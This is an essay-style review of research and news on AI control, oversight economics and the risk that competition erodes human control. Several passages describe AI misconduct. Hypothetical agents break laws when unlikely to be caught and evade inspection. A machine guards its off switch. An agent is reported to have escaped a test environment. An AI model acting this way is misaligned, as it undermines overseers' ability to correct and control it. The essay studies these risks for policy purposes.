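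Their conclusion about spending on safety is more robust. At a risk aversion of 1, the planner would permanently give up 87.5 percent of consumption to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. Using Jones's value of life lowers this only to about 80 percent. With growth of 30 percent a year, even people living on an eighth of their income would return to today's consumption in less than eight years.

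It is less clear that fast growth requires a takeover, because people can keep control through limits that seldom slow a machine down, as the port managers do by signing off only on explosives. Growiec and Prettner make the trade-off between growth and control look starker than it has to be. In their best case, which they call "cornucopia", the AI takes over, has good goals and keeps correcting them. People are safe and very rich, but they do not control the AI and could not change its goals if those turned out to be wrong.

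### When checking costs more than doing

Even if people know how to control a machine, they may not pay to do it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) treats oversight as an expense and compares it with the cost of having a machine do the work. More computing power and data keep lowering the cost of the work, but the cost of checking it depends on human time, which does not get cheaper in the same way.

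In the model, checking costs more when the checker is highly paid or when mistakes take a long time to show, and less when the checker is experienced. A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to find out whether a company was worth backing. Experience doesn't always make checking cheaper overall. If an expert works twice as fast as a junior colleague but charges three times as much per hour, each check costs 50 percent more.

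Comparing the two costs sorts tasks into four groups:

| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap for a machine to do** | safe to automate | firms may automate it unchecked |
| **Expensive for a machine to do** | people do it, and others can check it | people do it and rely on judgement |

Catalini and colleagues worry most about the top right group, which they expect to grow. A firm that uses AI there gets the savings immediately, while much of the harm may fall on others or be discovered only later. Recorded output rises, but some of it is worthless or dangerous.

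Catalini and colleagues also expect automation to reduce the supply of people who can check the machines' work. Beginners learn to recognise mistakes by doing routine work, and firms give that work to machines first. They cite research that found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Experienced workers correct the machines' mistakes, and their corrections become data for training better machines. AI could do the checking instead, but a checker trained in much the same way as the machine it checks may miss the same mistakes.

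Catalini and colleagues therefore reject Restrepo's conclusion that the economy would do just as well without human workers. They think the economy would still need people to decide what machines should aim for, check the results and take responsibility for them. Restrepo could reply that checking is one more task that computers will eventually do. That reply works only if people could trust the machine that does the checking, so the dispute can't be settled without solving the control problem.

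The gap between the two costs won't necessarily widen everywhere. A small program can check a very long proof, and a hydraulic press can test a steel beam without anyone understanding how an AI designed it. Catalini and colleagues themselves recommend tools that summarise a machine's behaviour for experts, and simulations in which beginners can practise. Their argument is most convincing for work whose effects appear slowly, such as redesigning a city's water supply.

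### What liability and insurance can do

Suppose an AI system decides when a building's lifts need repairs, and 1 percent of its decisions are wrong. An engineer can check each decision for $30 and will catch any error. If an error costs the firm $1,000, a check saves it $10 on average, so the firm skips the check. If a court would make the firm pay $5,000 for each error, a check saves $50 on average, so the firm does it. The firm starts checking when an error costs it more than $3,000.

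Liability helps here because tenants bear much of the harm from a faulty lift, and damages transfer that cost to the firm. But the firm's decision also depends on how often the system makes errors and how many of them the engineer can find:

| Error rate | Share of errors the check catches | Cost of an error to the firm | Average saving from a $30 check | Does the firm check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
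| 1% | all | $1,000 | $10 | no |
| 1% | all | $5,000 | $50 | yes |
| 0.5% | all | $5,000 | $25 | no |
| 1% | half | $5,000 | $25 | no |

As the system improves, the firm stops checking it. That is sensible if the remaining errors are no worse than the earlier ones, but dangerous if a few of them are enormous or if the prospect of being checked is the main reason the system behaves well.

When the engineer can no longer recognise the system's errors, liability can still keep the system out of the job but cannot make the checks useful. With no effective check, the firm expects to pay $50 in damages for each decision. If AI saves it only $40 a decision, the firm will go back to human inspectors, assuming its competitors face the same rule.

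Making firms pay damages works badly when the harm is larger than they can pay for. Suppose one decision in ten million causes a disaster costing $10 billion. The average harm is then $1,000 per decision. But a firm worth $100 million can lose only that much, so its own average loss is $10 per decision, and it skips a $30 check on each decision that would have prevented the disaster.

A government could require the firm to insure against the full $10 billion. An insurer would have to charge at least $1,000 for each unchecked decision but could charge far less for a checked one, which would give the firm a strong reason to pay for the check. The insurer must be able to tell whether the firm does the checks, so Catalini and colleagues want standard incident reports and records of AI systems' actions that outsiders can audit.

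Insurance also depends on failures being reasonably independent. An insurer can pay for one disaster out of premiums from thousands of firms. If all those firms use the same AI model and it fails everywhere on the same day, the insurer goes bankrupt. No policy can cover human extinction, because nobody would be left to make or pay a claim. For harms on that scale, governments would have to penalise firms for skipping checks even if nothing had gone wrong yet.

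Both remedies rely on people and firms fearing financial loss. They can give a firm a reason to buy existing oversight or pay for research into better methods. They do not restrain an AI that its owner can no longer control, because suing the owner would not change what the AI does.

### Which conclusions depend on control

Two results about wages hold whether or not humans control the machines. If machines can do all the work cheaply, nobody has a commercial reason to pay people more than the machines would cost. If the machine economy keeps growing while that limit on wages stays fixed, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Growth can also continue after humans lose control, though the extra output might be of no value to them.

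The reassuring conclusions are about what people receive, and most of them need machines that serve people:

| Conclusion | If people control the machines | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Wages cannot exceed the cost of replacing a worker | holds | holds, and an AI might pay less or nothing |
| Labour's share of income tends to zero | holds | holds |
| Full automation speeds up growth | holds | can hold, but the output may be useless to people |
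| Owners of capital receive most of the income | holds | they receive what the AI leaves them |
| Taxes and transfers can make up for lost wages | holds, if governments choose to use them | fails, unless the AI allows it |
| Total wages stay at or above their level before AGI | holds, if land and energy are not scarce | fails if the AI can seize property or force people to work |
| Liability leads firms to check more | holds, for harms they can pay for | fails for any AI its owner cannot restrain |

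An AI with the right goals could produce the results in the middle column without human control, as in Growiec and Prettner's best case. People would then depend on its goals staying right.

The finding that firms skip unprofitable checks describes how people behave before they lose control. It holds even if engineers have solved the control problem, because a firm can leave a working safety method unused just as it can skip a $30 inspection.

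Korinek and Suh suggest that a society could reserve certain jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, even after machines became able to do them. They find that enough reserved jobs could keep wages growing after full automation became technically possible. Reserving the jobs of judges, lawmakers and police officers would also let people keep control of the institutions that enforce ownership and collect taxes. The society would have to make that choice while it could still stop machines from taking those jobs.

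## How competition leads firms and states to give up control

A society could keep people in charge of its machines by reserving certain jobs for humans or requiring human checks. These measures add expense and delay, so a firm or government that adopts them may lose out to a rival that does not. Firms and governments that know how to control their machines may therefore give up that control, even if none of them wants this result.

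### A game between two firms

Suppose two shipping companies run their fleets with AI. Each can pay staff to check the AI's decisions, or drop the checks and move cargo faster. Their yearly profits, in millions of dollars, depend on what both do:

| | Firm B keeps oversight | Firm B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps oversight** | 5 each | A 1, B 8 |
| **Firm A drops it** | A 8, B 1 | 3 each |

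If firm B keeps oversight, firm A earns 8 by dropping it and 5 by keeping it. If B drops oversight, A earns 3 by dropping it and 1 by keeping it. Each firm earns more by dropping oversight whatever the other does, so both drop it and earn 3, when they would have earned 5 by both keeping it. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one Salib and Goldstein described between people and AI, except that here the players are human and their machines may be perfectly obedient.

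A fine of more than 3 reverses the result. If the fine is 4, a firm that drops oversight earns 4 instead of 5 when its rival keeps it, and loses 1 instead of earning 1 when its rival drops it too. Both firms therefore keep oversight, and neither pays the fine. The managers still want profit as much as before, so the outcome depends on enforcement, not on human nature. If enforcement is less reliable, the fine must be larger. It must exceed 6 if inspectors catch half of all violations, and 30 if they catch one in ten, which a firm of this size might be unable to pay.

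The firms might both keep oversight without a regulator if they compete year after year and can see what the other is doing. Suppose each keeps oversight until the other drops it, then drops it for good. The first firm to drop oversight earns 8 that year and 3 a year afterwards, instead of 5 every year. It does at least as well by keeping oversight if its yearly discount factor is at least 0.6. The arrangement fails if one year's lead is enough to drive the rival out of business, because nobody is then left to retaliate.

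### Influence that comes from being needed

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that pressures like these could permanently end human influence over society, even if AI improves gradually and no machine ever plans a takeover. They make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures now give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will last.
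2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, and partly because these systems run on human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. A loss of influence in one system leads to losses in the others.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may be unable even to feed themselves.

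The second claim is the most original. People have explicit influence when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and implicit influence because others need them. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has a reason to keep them healthy and educated even when no election is due. Dictators have needed police, who could refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

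In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income goes to workers. Shops stock what ordinary people want largely because those people have wages to spend. A firm that replaces its workers with AI avoids minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, since the law puts few equivalent costs on AI. The expectation of automation can also speed it up. For example, students who expect machines to take over translation may not learn languages, which leaves fewer people able to do the work.

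Culture has similarly depended on people. An ideology that destroys the communities that believe in it tends to disappear with them. If AI systems come to write, recommend and read much of what circulates, an idea could keep spreading however much it harmed people. Kulveit and colleagues give an early and mostly harmless example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile persona called Sydney. Stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies adopted the persona after a few lines of prompting. However, human journalists and users made Sydney famous, so the persona did not spread without people.

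### How one loss leads to another

States can regulate companies and voters can replace governments, so a healthy system can help correct a failing one. Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful influence can spread through the same channels. Their example is the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to shape both legislation and public opinion. The example is less bleak than they suggest, because many governments eventually banned cigarette advertising and taxed cigarettes heavily. But the correction was slow, and tobacco companies still depended on human customers throughout.

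Trying to fix the problem in one area can also create it in another. Suppose wages collapse and a government replaces them with payments funded by taxes on AI companies. Household incomes recover, but citizens now rely on the government for money, and its revenue no longer depends on their earnings. It could cut payments to a region that voted against it without losing revenue. Similarly, a government with enough power to protect people from AI-written propaganda would also have the power to decide what they read.

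### Selection for machines that escape limits

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects competition to change the machines as well as the institutions that use them. Like Ellen, he relies on natural selection, but he argues that companies and their customers do the selecting, long before machines can maintain themselves. Web browsers have already changed this way. Users abandoned Internet Explorer for Chrome, and Microsoft later built a browser on the same technology as Chrome.

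Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when it expects to get away with it. It may seldom do so, but the company earns more when it does, and competitors copy what succeeds. Agents that are awkward to switch off also tend to last longer. A manager can easily replace an agent that only writes advertisements, but may keep a mediocre one that also runs the payroll and the ordering system. If months pass without a mistake, the manager may stop checking the agent's work to save money.

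People can also select for obedience, as they did in breeding dogs, which are far easier to live with than the wolves they descend from. Hendrycks notes that customers will favour useful agents but may also favour agents that only appear useful, and the two become harder to tell apart as agents come to know more than their users.

Penalties have a similar weakness. A fine larger than the profit from lawbreaking would favour the honest agent of the two, provided inspectors could catch the other. But if inspectors catch and remove 900 of 1,000 lawbreaking agents and companies copy the other 100, the next generation will descend from agents that were hard to catch, so inspection has to improve along with the machines.

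Hendrycks contrasts Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, with modern neural networks to argue that competition already erodes safety. Engineers could inspect Deep Blue's rules, whereas nobody wrote the rules a neural network follows. Developers did give up transparency for performance, but this does not show that they abandoned a safer method that worked equally well, because programs like Deep Blue could never have written essays or software. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented global coordination could stop the competition and the selection it drives.

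### If every machine obeys its user

According to Kulveit and colleagues, people could lose their influence even if each AI system followed its instructions. Suppose the director of a haulage firm tells the firm's AI to keep its human dispatchers, and the AI does. Rivals without human dispatchers charge less, and eventually one of them buys the firm. The director controlled the AI throughout but could not both keep the dispatchers and stay in business.

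The director would still have a remedy that would not work against misaligned machines. A law could require every firm to employ dispatchers, and obedient machines would comply. When machines are obedient, people therefore lose influence through competition only if they also fail to agree on rules or to enforce them. Kulveit and colleagues think this failure is likely, because the more a rule reduces profits, the more firms gain by evading it, and countries that adopt costly rules may fall behind those that do not.

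Even if the machines obey orders, a small group might be the only people giving them. If a hundred owners commanded all the machines, nearly everyone would have lost control, but humanity as a whole would not, since those owners could still change course together. The owners might eventually lose control too. Kulveit and colleagues mention Beren Millidge's comparison with England's landed aristocracy, which was powerful when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs.

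### The comparison with oil states

Rentier states live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on labour, so they already depend relatively little on their citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues, like Binder, argue that such states can ignore their people more easily, because untaxed citizens take less part in politics and the government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. They contrast these states with South Korea and Taiwan, where they think investment in education helped bring about democracy two generations later.

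These cases fit the argument but are a weak test of it. Many oil states were autocracies before anyone found oil there, so oil may only have kept those governments in power. Norway was an established democracy when companies struck oil in its waters in 1969, and it has remained one. But Norway still taxes wages heavily and needs its people to work, so its case doesn't show what would happen to a democracy that needed neither their taxes nor their work. China has needed educated workers for decades without becoming a democracy, so a state that needs its people may provide schools and hospitals but still deny them a vote.

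The comparison with oil states understates the danger in one respect, because those states need soldiers, police and officials, and a state with capable enough robots might not. It may overstate the danger in another, because citizens could own shares in the machines directly, whereas oil usually belongs to the state. Norway's experience suggests that institutions are more likely to survive if they exist before the new revenue arrives.

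### Taxing the machines' output

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) fear that AI will create rentier states. Partly for this reason, their paper *Position* calls for researchers to study a token tax and for governments to adopt one early. A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models process text and AI companies bill customers. Under a 10 percent tax, a company that charged $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents.

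The companies that own the data centres would check the bills. They would first try to verify the number of tokens from outside the model. If that failed, they would apply a standard rate based on average use, and if that failed too, they would inspect the system itself. Governments would collect the tax where customers use the AI, so countries without their own AI companies would also receive revenue.

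A token tax could pay for schools and pensions, but it would do little to preserve citizens' implicit influence, because a government funded by the tax would depend on their work as little as an oil state does. The tax would not keep many people in their jobs either. Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI services that one business sells to another, which would presumably include most of the AI that replaces office staff. Even without the exemption, if AI did work for $2 that costs $30 when a person does it, a 10 percent tax would raise the AI's price only to $2.20.

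In the two-firm game, a tax that both firms pay equally leaves the advantage of dropping oversight unchanged. A government could instead charge less to firms that keep oversight, and a discount worth more than 3 would have the same effect as the fine. A robot that runs a model on its own computer is harder to tax because its operator buys no tokens. Irwin and colleagues list models that users run themselves as an unsolved problem, along with the risk that the countries leading in AI would veto the tax.

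### Whether people would lose power, and how quickly

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, questions whether people must lose power whenever AI gains it. Illegitimate power over someone comes at that person's expense, but one person can gain the power to do things without another losing it. For example, a researcher who discovers a cure for cancer may gain wealth while the patients gain years of healthy life. Similarly, an AI that could design medicines and build houses need not make anyone less capable.

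Bales distinguishes three ways in which people could lose power. AI might control them illegitimately (domination), leave them unable to build decent lives (incapacitation), or take away humanity's say in where civilisation goes (disenfranchisement). People could suffer one without the others. For example, Kulveit and colleagues describe "relative disempowerment", in which people live comfortably in a growing economy but have less and less say in what it produces.

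Bales also argues that an AI has most reason to dominate people if it is strong enough to control them but still wants their labour or fears their resistance. A much stronger AI might leave them alone. Bales finds it partly reassuring that nobody would need people, while Kulveit and colleagues worry about people for that same reason. Both can be right, since an AI with no use for people has little reason to oppress or consult them. Bales's argument only partly answers theirs, because he is writing about AI systems that seize power and sets aside what many systems with modest goals might do together.

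Others doubt that institutions would give up control so quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect advanced AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the technology can do. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, the adoption of AI lags decades behind its invention, largely because of safety concerns.

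This matters most for machines with physical capabilities, which regulators can keep out of hospitals and off roads until they pass tests. Unregulated work can change much faster. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said its AI, Claude, wrote over 90 percent of the company's code in September 2026. Delay also helps only if people use the extra time, since Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of control that could take decades. Kapoor and colleagues agree that institutions need serious reform, and they want society to become better at withstanding failures instead of relying on well-behaved AI alone.

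### The dispute of November 2026

In October 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry had reached a "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he said people in the industry held this view because they thought the outcome was inevitable, not because they thought it was good, and that he urged his audience to reject it. If two competing firms choose each year whether to keep oversight, a belief that its loss is inevitable can fulfil itself, because a firm that is certain its rival will drop oversight does best to drop it too.

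The disagreement became much more public on 25 November, when the news site Axios published Madison Mills's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026). Mills wrote that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less once the cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers.

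Mills also listed past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei had said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries used them first. The second remark applies the reasoning of the two-firm game to states. But he had added that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" earlier that month.

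Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Mills's second report, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), quotes his complaint that rival executives repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". He also thought companies might need to slow or stop some uses of AI, including building more powerful AI without enough human supervision. Axios stood by its reporting, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

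Amodei's distinction is easier to apply to a car than to a tax office. An AI that assesses every return, drafts every new rule and advises the minister on which rules to adopt has only completed tasks, but the minister may no longer decide very much. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to lose control in roughly this way, with elected politicians still formally in charge. Amodei's complaint about his rivals also has some merit, because a company can praise human control while selling products that are competitive because they need less of it.

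On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a more concrete proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and to loosen them only as safeguards improve and people become more capable. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would measure progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Such limits might slow the development of the most capable models, but they would not restrict how many robots a permitted model could command.

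OpenAI unilaterally suspended work on its strongest models in September after one of its AI agents broke out of a closed test environment. It said the suspension came "at a real competitive cost", and it wants shared rules so that careful companies do not fall behind. But as Constantin points out, the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to a company that did not. Without inspections and a penalty, a company that signed the agreement could still gain by breaking it.

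## Proposals to change human nature or social organisation

Fines, taxes and agreements between companies leave people and institutions much as they are. Some writers doubt that these measures will be enough and want to change human biology, the world's system of government or its economy. Others want only to stop people from building one kind of machine.

### Changing people

The most ambitious proposal is to make people morally better by biological means. *Unfit for the future* (Savulescu and Persson, 2012), a summary of the book of the same name, argues that human morality evolved in groups of no more than about 150 people with simple tools. People therefore care most about their friends, their families and the near future, and feel less responsible for harm they cause as part of a crowd. These habits are dangerous now that people own nuclear weapons and can change the climate. An earlier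 paper, *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (Persson and Savulescu, 2011), lists AI among the technologies that might give millions of people the power to destroy life on Earth.

Their case depends on harm being easier to do than good. A person stays alive only while every necessary condition holds, so removing any one of them is enough to kill. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. The campaign that eradicated smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country, whereas someone who released a modified virus in the world's main airports could start an epidemic much faster.

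Savulescu and Persson want research into moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs, genetic changes or devices that act on the brain to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. It would supplement moral education, which they think has had only modest success since the time of Buddha, Confucius and Socrates.

Nothing comparable exists yet. *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters* lists some drugs with moral side effects. Propranolol, a heart drug, can reduce implicit racial bias, and some antidepressants make people fairer and more willing to cooperate. These drugs change particular attitudes. According to *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, brain stimulation is also more likely to shift some moral decisions than to improve a person's morals overall. Persson and Savulescu admit that effective techniques are not imminent and may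 come too late.

The philosopher John Harris, one of Persson and Savulescu's most persistent critics, argues in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) that the only reliable methods of moral enhancement are old ones, such as education and parental supervision, and methods that improve thinking in general. He also fears that people who could not do wrong would no longer be free. Persson and Savulescu reply that this does not follow, whether or not free choices can be fully determined by causes. If they can, enhancement merely changes the causes. If they cannot, no drug can fully determine them. They add that the most virtuous people alive today are no less free than anyone else.

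That is a fair defence of voluntary treatment. But in 2008 Persson and Savulescu argued that moral enhancement should be compulsory, and someone forced to take a drug has lost a freedom, regardless of how it affects their later choices.

Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, discuss an imagined "God Machine", a computer that predicts everyone's decisions and blocks only the atrocious ones. They argue that it would leave people extensive freedom and that protecting victims justifies the freedom it takes away. The idea is circular as an answer to the control problem, because somebody would have to keep the computer within limits even though it could foresee and block any decision, including a decision to switch it off.

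Another objection is that the people who develop and select the treatments would be the same flawed people who need them. In a blog post, Andersson (2014) argues that moral enhancement won't work "for the very reason it is claimed to be desirable". Savulescu and Persson accept the difficulty and reply only that the situation is desperate enough to justify the risk.

They do not expect voters to do better. If each of 10,001 voters independently has a 51 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. But if a bias towards the near future lowers each voter's chance to 49 percent, that figure falls to about 2 percent. The same arithmetic would apply to a vote on moral enhancement. Philosophers have not settled what voters should choose either. *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* (Kudlek, 2022) describes the debate as extremely polarised,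 with no consensus on any relevant aspect.

Even if these proposals succeeded completely, the control problem would remain unsolved. Kinder people still could not read a neural network's goals from its weights or follow a machine that does a year's work in a week. They might be more willing to wait until somebody had solved the problem, which could matter a great deal. Whether a partial improvement would be enough depends on how many people can cause a disaster.

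### Policing people and governing states

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what would happen if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and he regards this as luck. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, but a technology cannot be uninvented once it exists.

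His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for more than a decade. The default condition has three features:

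- States cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Moral enhancement would address the last feature, but Bostrom expects it to help little if a technology lets anyone cause destruction. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would reduce the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 percent. For example, suppose the number of such people needed to cause devastation is between one and a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing people would then lower the risk by about 5 percentage points.

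He thinks changing people's motives would help more where only a few powerful states can do the damage. Two nuclear powers that felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do would have little reason to strike first. Superintelligence is closer to this case for now, because only a few companies and states have enough computing power to build it. Changing the motives of a few hundred executives, engineers and officials could therefore achieve more than slightly improving everyone's.

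Bostrom turns to the other two features for a general solution. One remedy is preventive policing so effective that almost nobody could carry out a destructive act. In an extreme version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends suspicious ones to human officers, who can call the wearer or send police or a drone. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output.

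The other remedy is global governance strong enough to stop states from using a dangerous technology, including any inspections needed. Some threats would require both remedies, since a state that refused to police its own people could endanger everyone else. He thinks these systems might have to be in place before the danger appears, because the warning could be as short as hours or days.

Nobody has built anything on this scale. Treaties have helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, but Bostrom points out that decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament, even though both superpowers knew they might be annihilated.

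Bostrom acknowledges that his own remedies are dangerous. Surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion or help an intolerant majority crush unpopular opinions. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Keeping the system on standby until an emergency would reduce these dangers, but whoever came to power later would inherit it. Bostrom does not decide whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

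Such a surveillance system would avoid the problem of controlling a superintelligence by stopping anyone from building one. It would also create a smaller control problem, since people would need AI to monitor eight billion recordings. A program that only recognises suspicious hand movements is much easier to restrain than a superintelligence. But a more capable AI that took over the system would gain control of police drones and cameras on every person.

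### Changing what the economy rewards

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that an economy devoted to endless growth is unlikely to produce AI that serves human wellbeing. They belong to the post-growth school, whose members want wealthy countries to stop pursuing growth in national income and aim to provide enough for everyone within environmental limits.

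Proposals to change social organisation would turn AI companies into collectively owned non-profits, or bring development under national or international control in an institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Governments would cap the energy and computing that AI may use, tax its environmental damage and guarantee people jobs. Developers would favour specialised tools over agents that act on their own.

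*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) describes how markets might harm people even if every machine did what its firm required. Firms that keep more of their earnings can grow faster, so competition favours those that pay less in wages, taxes and dividends. Suppose two automated firms start at the same size and each earn 10 percent a year on their capital. One pays half of this to its owners and grows by 5 percent a year, while the other has no owners to pay and grows by 10 percent. After 50 years, the ownerless firm is about ten times as large as the other.

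Pueyo concludes that rich people would be no safer than anyone else, since an automated economy could run without investors too. He finds this hopeful because it gives the people best placed to block reform a reason to support it. But his thought experiment assumes that governments barely restrain firms. A law requiring every firm to have human owners and pay them a dividend would remove the ownerless firm's advantage without ending growth.

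O'Neill and colleagues also want machines that satisfice, which means meeting several minimum standards at once without pushing any goal to the extreme. They think an AI told to ensure that everyone has enough, within environmental limits, is less likely to behave like a paperclip maximiser than one told to maximise national income.

This would remove one reason to seize resources, but a machine with modest goals can still have a reason to resist control. Suppose a machine's task is to keep a city fed, and it expects a 99 percent chance of success. If guarding its off switch would raise that chance to 99.9 percent, it has a reason to do so, unless its designers also tell it what chance is high enough. They would then have to specify the right standards and get the machine to adopt them, which is the ordinary problem of alignment.

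O'Neill and colleagues also assume too direct a link between the economy's goal and the machine's. They write that building general AI in a growth-oriented economy would train it to pursue growth, but developers reward language models for other things, such as finishing tasks. The argument is much better when applied to how fast companies release these models and how carefully they check them, which the economy does affect. In the game between two shipping companies, a firm with less to gain from beating its rival would have less reason to drop oversight.

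But profit is only one motive for racing. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and the Soviet Union, which had no shareholders, tested an atomic bomb just over four years after the United States. Cooperatives, non-profits and CERN all exist, but no rich country has deliberately reorganised its whole economy to end growth. Doing so might take longer than building the machines that worry O'Neill and colleagues.

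They also suggest that general AI could work out people's real needs and the most efficient ways to meet them, with citizens voting on its proposals. This fits badly with their preference for simple tools. If only the AI understood the plans, citizens might soon be approving whatever it recommended.

Caps on computing are the part of the plan most relevant to control. They limit what anyone can build, regardless of the owner's intentions or the machine's goals, and governments could adopt them without giving up growth.

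### Leaving the machine unbuilt

In *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*, the historian Michael Bess imagines a robot that improves its own body and software, becomes better at improving itself, and within weeks is beyond its designers' understanding. He argues that built-in rules would not help, because a truly autonomous machine would find ways round them, and a machine that couldn't would be much less useful. In his view, people therefore have to choose between limited machines they control and powerful ones they do not. He proposes putting off the powerful ones until people are completely certain that they are harmless.

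The choice is less stark than he suggests, because a robot can plan its own route while a safety filter limits how close it comes to people. His rule also requires complete certainty, a standard that no aircraft or medicine meets, so in practice it would postpone such machines forever.

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes a narrower restriction, which would allow AI that is highly autonomous, broadly capable or highly intelligent, but not AI that combines all three at or above the level of the most capable people. It would permit a protein-design system far better than any chemist, provided the system did nothing else. Developers who combined the three would be strictly liable for any harm, and governments would set hard limits on the computing power used to train and run AI.

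Computing power is a convenient thing to limit because advanced chips are scarce and easy to count. One company makes the machines that etch them, and another manufactures most of them. Aguirre would also build controls into the chips:

- A chip could stop working unless it regularly received a new licence, and several parties might have to sign each one.
- It could refuse to connect to any chip outside an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster.
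- It could prove roughly where it is by answering a signal quickly. A reply that arrives within two milliseconds has travelled at most 600 kilometres there and back at the speed of light, so the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away.

These controls would monitor a few large companies and their data centres, so they would be far less intrusive than making everyone wear a camera around their neck. Similar hardware already locks phones that their owners report stolen.

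Aguirre admits that the limits would weaken as software improved. In a study he cites, the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If all AI improved at that rate, a system that now needs 100 times the permitted computing would fit under the limit in about five years. The limit would have to keep falling, and could eventually affect ordinary computers.

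In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, well below outside estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023. The coalition would also track advanced chips, restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so a hidden cluster of that size would need about two years at full speed to reach the training limit.

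The campaign for a ban on superintelligence continued in September 2026, when Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Such a ban would be hard to apply directly, because no general test can identify a superintelligent program in advance. Inspectors would need a substitute they can measure, such as computing power.

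States have given up some technologies. Aguirre's example is that no army has bred cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, although it would probably be possible. He concedes that armies made this choice themselves, and that the record of stopping a major power from getting a technology it strongly wants "isn't great".

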